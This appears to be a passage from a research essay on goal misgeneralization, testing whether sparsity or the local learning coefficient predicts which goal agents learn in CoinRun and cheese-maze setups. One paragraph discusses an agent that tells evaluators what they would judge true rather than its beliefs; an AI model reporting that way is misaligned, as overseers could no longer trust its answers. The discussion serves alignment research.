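Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prefer hypotheses that depend on as few features as possible. They assume that experience already comes divided into distinguished features, such as sights and sounds. The wall and the coin are again equally sparse if each counts as one feature, but the wall is sparser if recognising it takes one feature and recognising the coin takes several. To argue from sparsity, we therefore first have to establish which features the network starts from.

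### A coin in one dimension

Levine proposes a version of CoinRun that may be small enough to solve exactly. The agent moves along a line, and a two-layer network learns by gradient descent on the logistic loss to imitate optimal play. The coin is at the right end except in a small fraction of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right when the coin is on the left. The answer may depend on the fraction of unusual episodes, the width of the network and the way its inputs are encoded.

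For linear policies, Levine reports that the problem is solved. The encoding decides the outcome, and the starting weights don't matter. The two corridor signals show how this can happen. Let the network receive the wall signal multiplied by r and the coin signal multiplied by s, both positive:

f = θ₁·r·x₁ + θ₂·s·x₂

If the signals always agree, every gradient step changes (θ₁, θ₂) by a multiple of (r, s). The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing in that direction until their starting values are negligible. When the wall is ahead and the coin is behind, the output is then close to a positive multiple of r² − s², so the agent goes right if r is larger than s and follows the coin if s is larger.

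In the squared-error version of this problem, K depends only on θ₁r + θ₂s, so the LLC is 1/2 at every solution, whatever values the encoding gives r and s. Doubling the scale of the wall signal can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour without changing the LLC of any solution.

If a small fraction of the training episodes contain conflicts and the labels follow the coin, only weights with θ₂s greater than |θ₁|r classify every input correctly. Gradient descent eventually finds such weights, but may take a long time if conflicts are rare.

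The result for linear policies also holds for the usual infinite-width approximations to neural networks, if training converges as those approximations assume. In September 2026, Levine listed the problem as open for finite-width networks, even with two hidden units and no unusual episodes. No solution seems to have appeared since.

### Can the geometry identify the mechanism?

A good reply to these objections is that the LLC depends on how a network's weights produce its outputs, not just on the outputs. It may therefore carry information about the network's internal mechanism, which determines what the network does on new inputs. In the four-room example, the goal with one shared detector had the lower LLC, and a shared detector would probably also work in a fifth room.

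*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why information about the mechanism would be valuable. It compares an agent that honestly reports its beliefs with one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both agents can earn full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest one. A strategy that also used the LLC would depend on the weights, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but someone would still have to show that the honest agent has the lower LLC.

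The most direct evidence that the LLC can reflect mechanism comes from the cheese grid. Elliott and colleagues took networks trained with α above zero and estimated their LLCs using only the states with the cheese in the corner. In those states the second and third policies are both optimal, so they have the same regret. Even so, the LLC estimate often spiked or suddenly changed slope when the network switched from one policy to the other. In one version of the paper, they conclude that the LLC seems to capture changes in the underlying algorithm. In another, they put these estimates in an appendix and add that they varied much more, within and between runs, than those made on the full training distribution.

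This evidence has other limits. The networks learned to follow the cheese because it moved during training, so the experiment doesn't show which policy they would have learned if it had always stayed in the corner. The LLC estimates may also reflect how close each network's move probabilities are to 0 or 1, which can change while the preferred moves stay the same. A visible change at the switch doesn't show that one policy consistently has the lower LLC.

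It is also unclear whether the lowest LLC determines which mechanism a network uses. Levine poses this as an open problem for networks that add numbers modulo p. Some exact solutions build the answer from waves, with a single frequency in each hidden unit. Levine asks whether, near such a solution, every exact solution with the smallest LLC has this form. The first interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden units.

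To test the reply directly, one could train many mice with the cheese always in the corner, estimate their LLCs on those 120 states, and then move the cheese to see which mice go to the corner and which follow the cheese. If the two groups had clearly different LLCs, the next step would be to change the architecture so that the order of the LLCs reversed. If the reply is right, the other goal should then become the more common one. The bracket experiments couldn't settle this, because ordinary difficulty could also explain their result.
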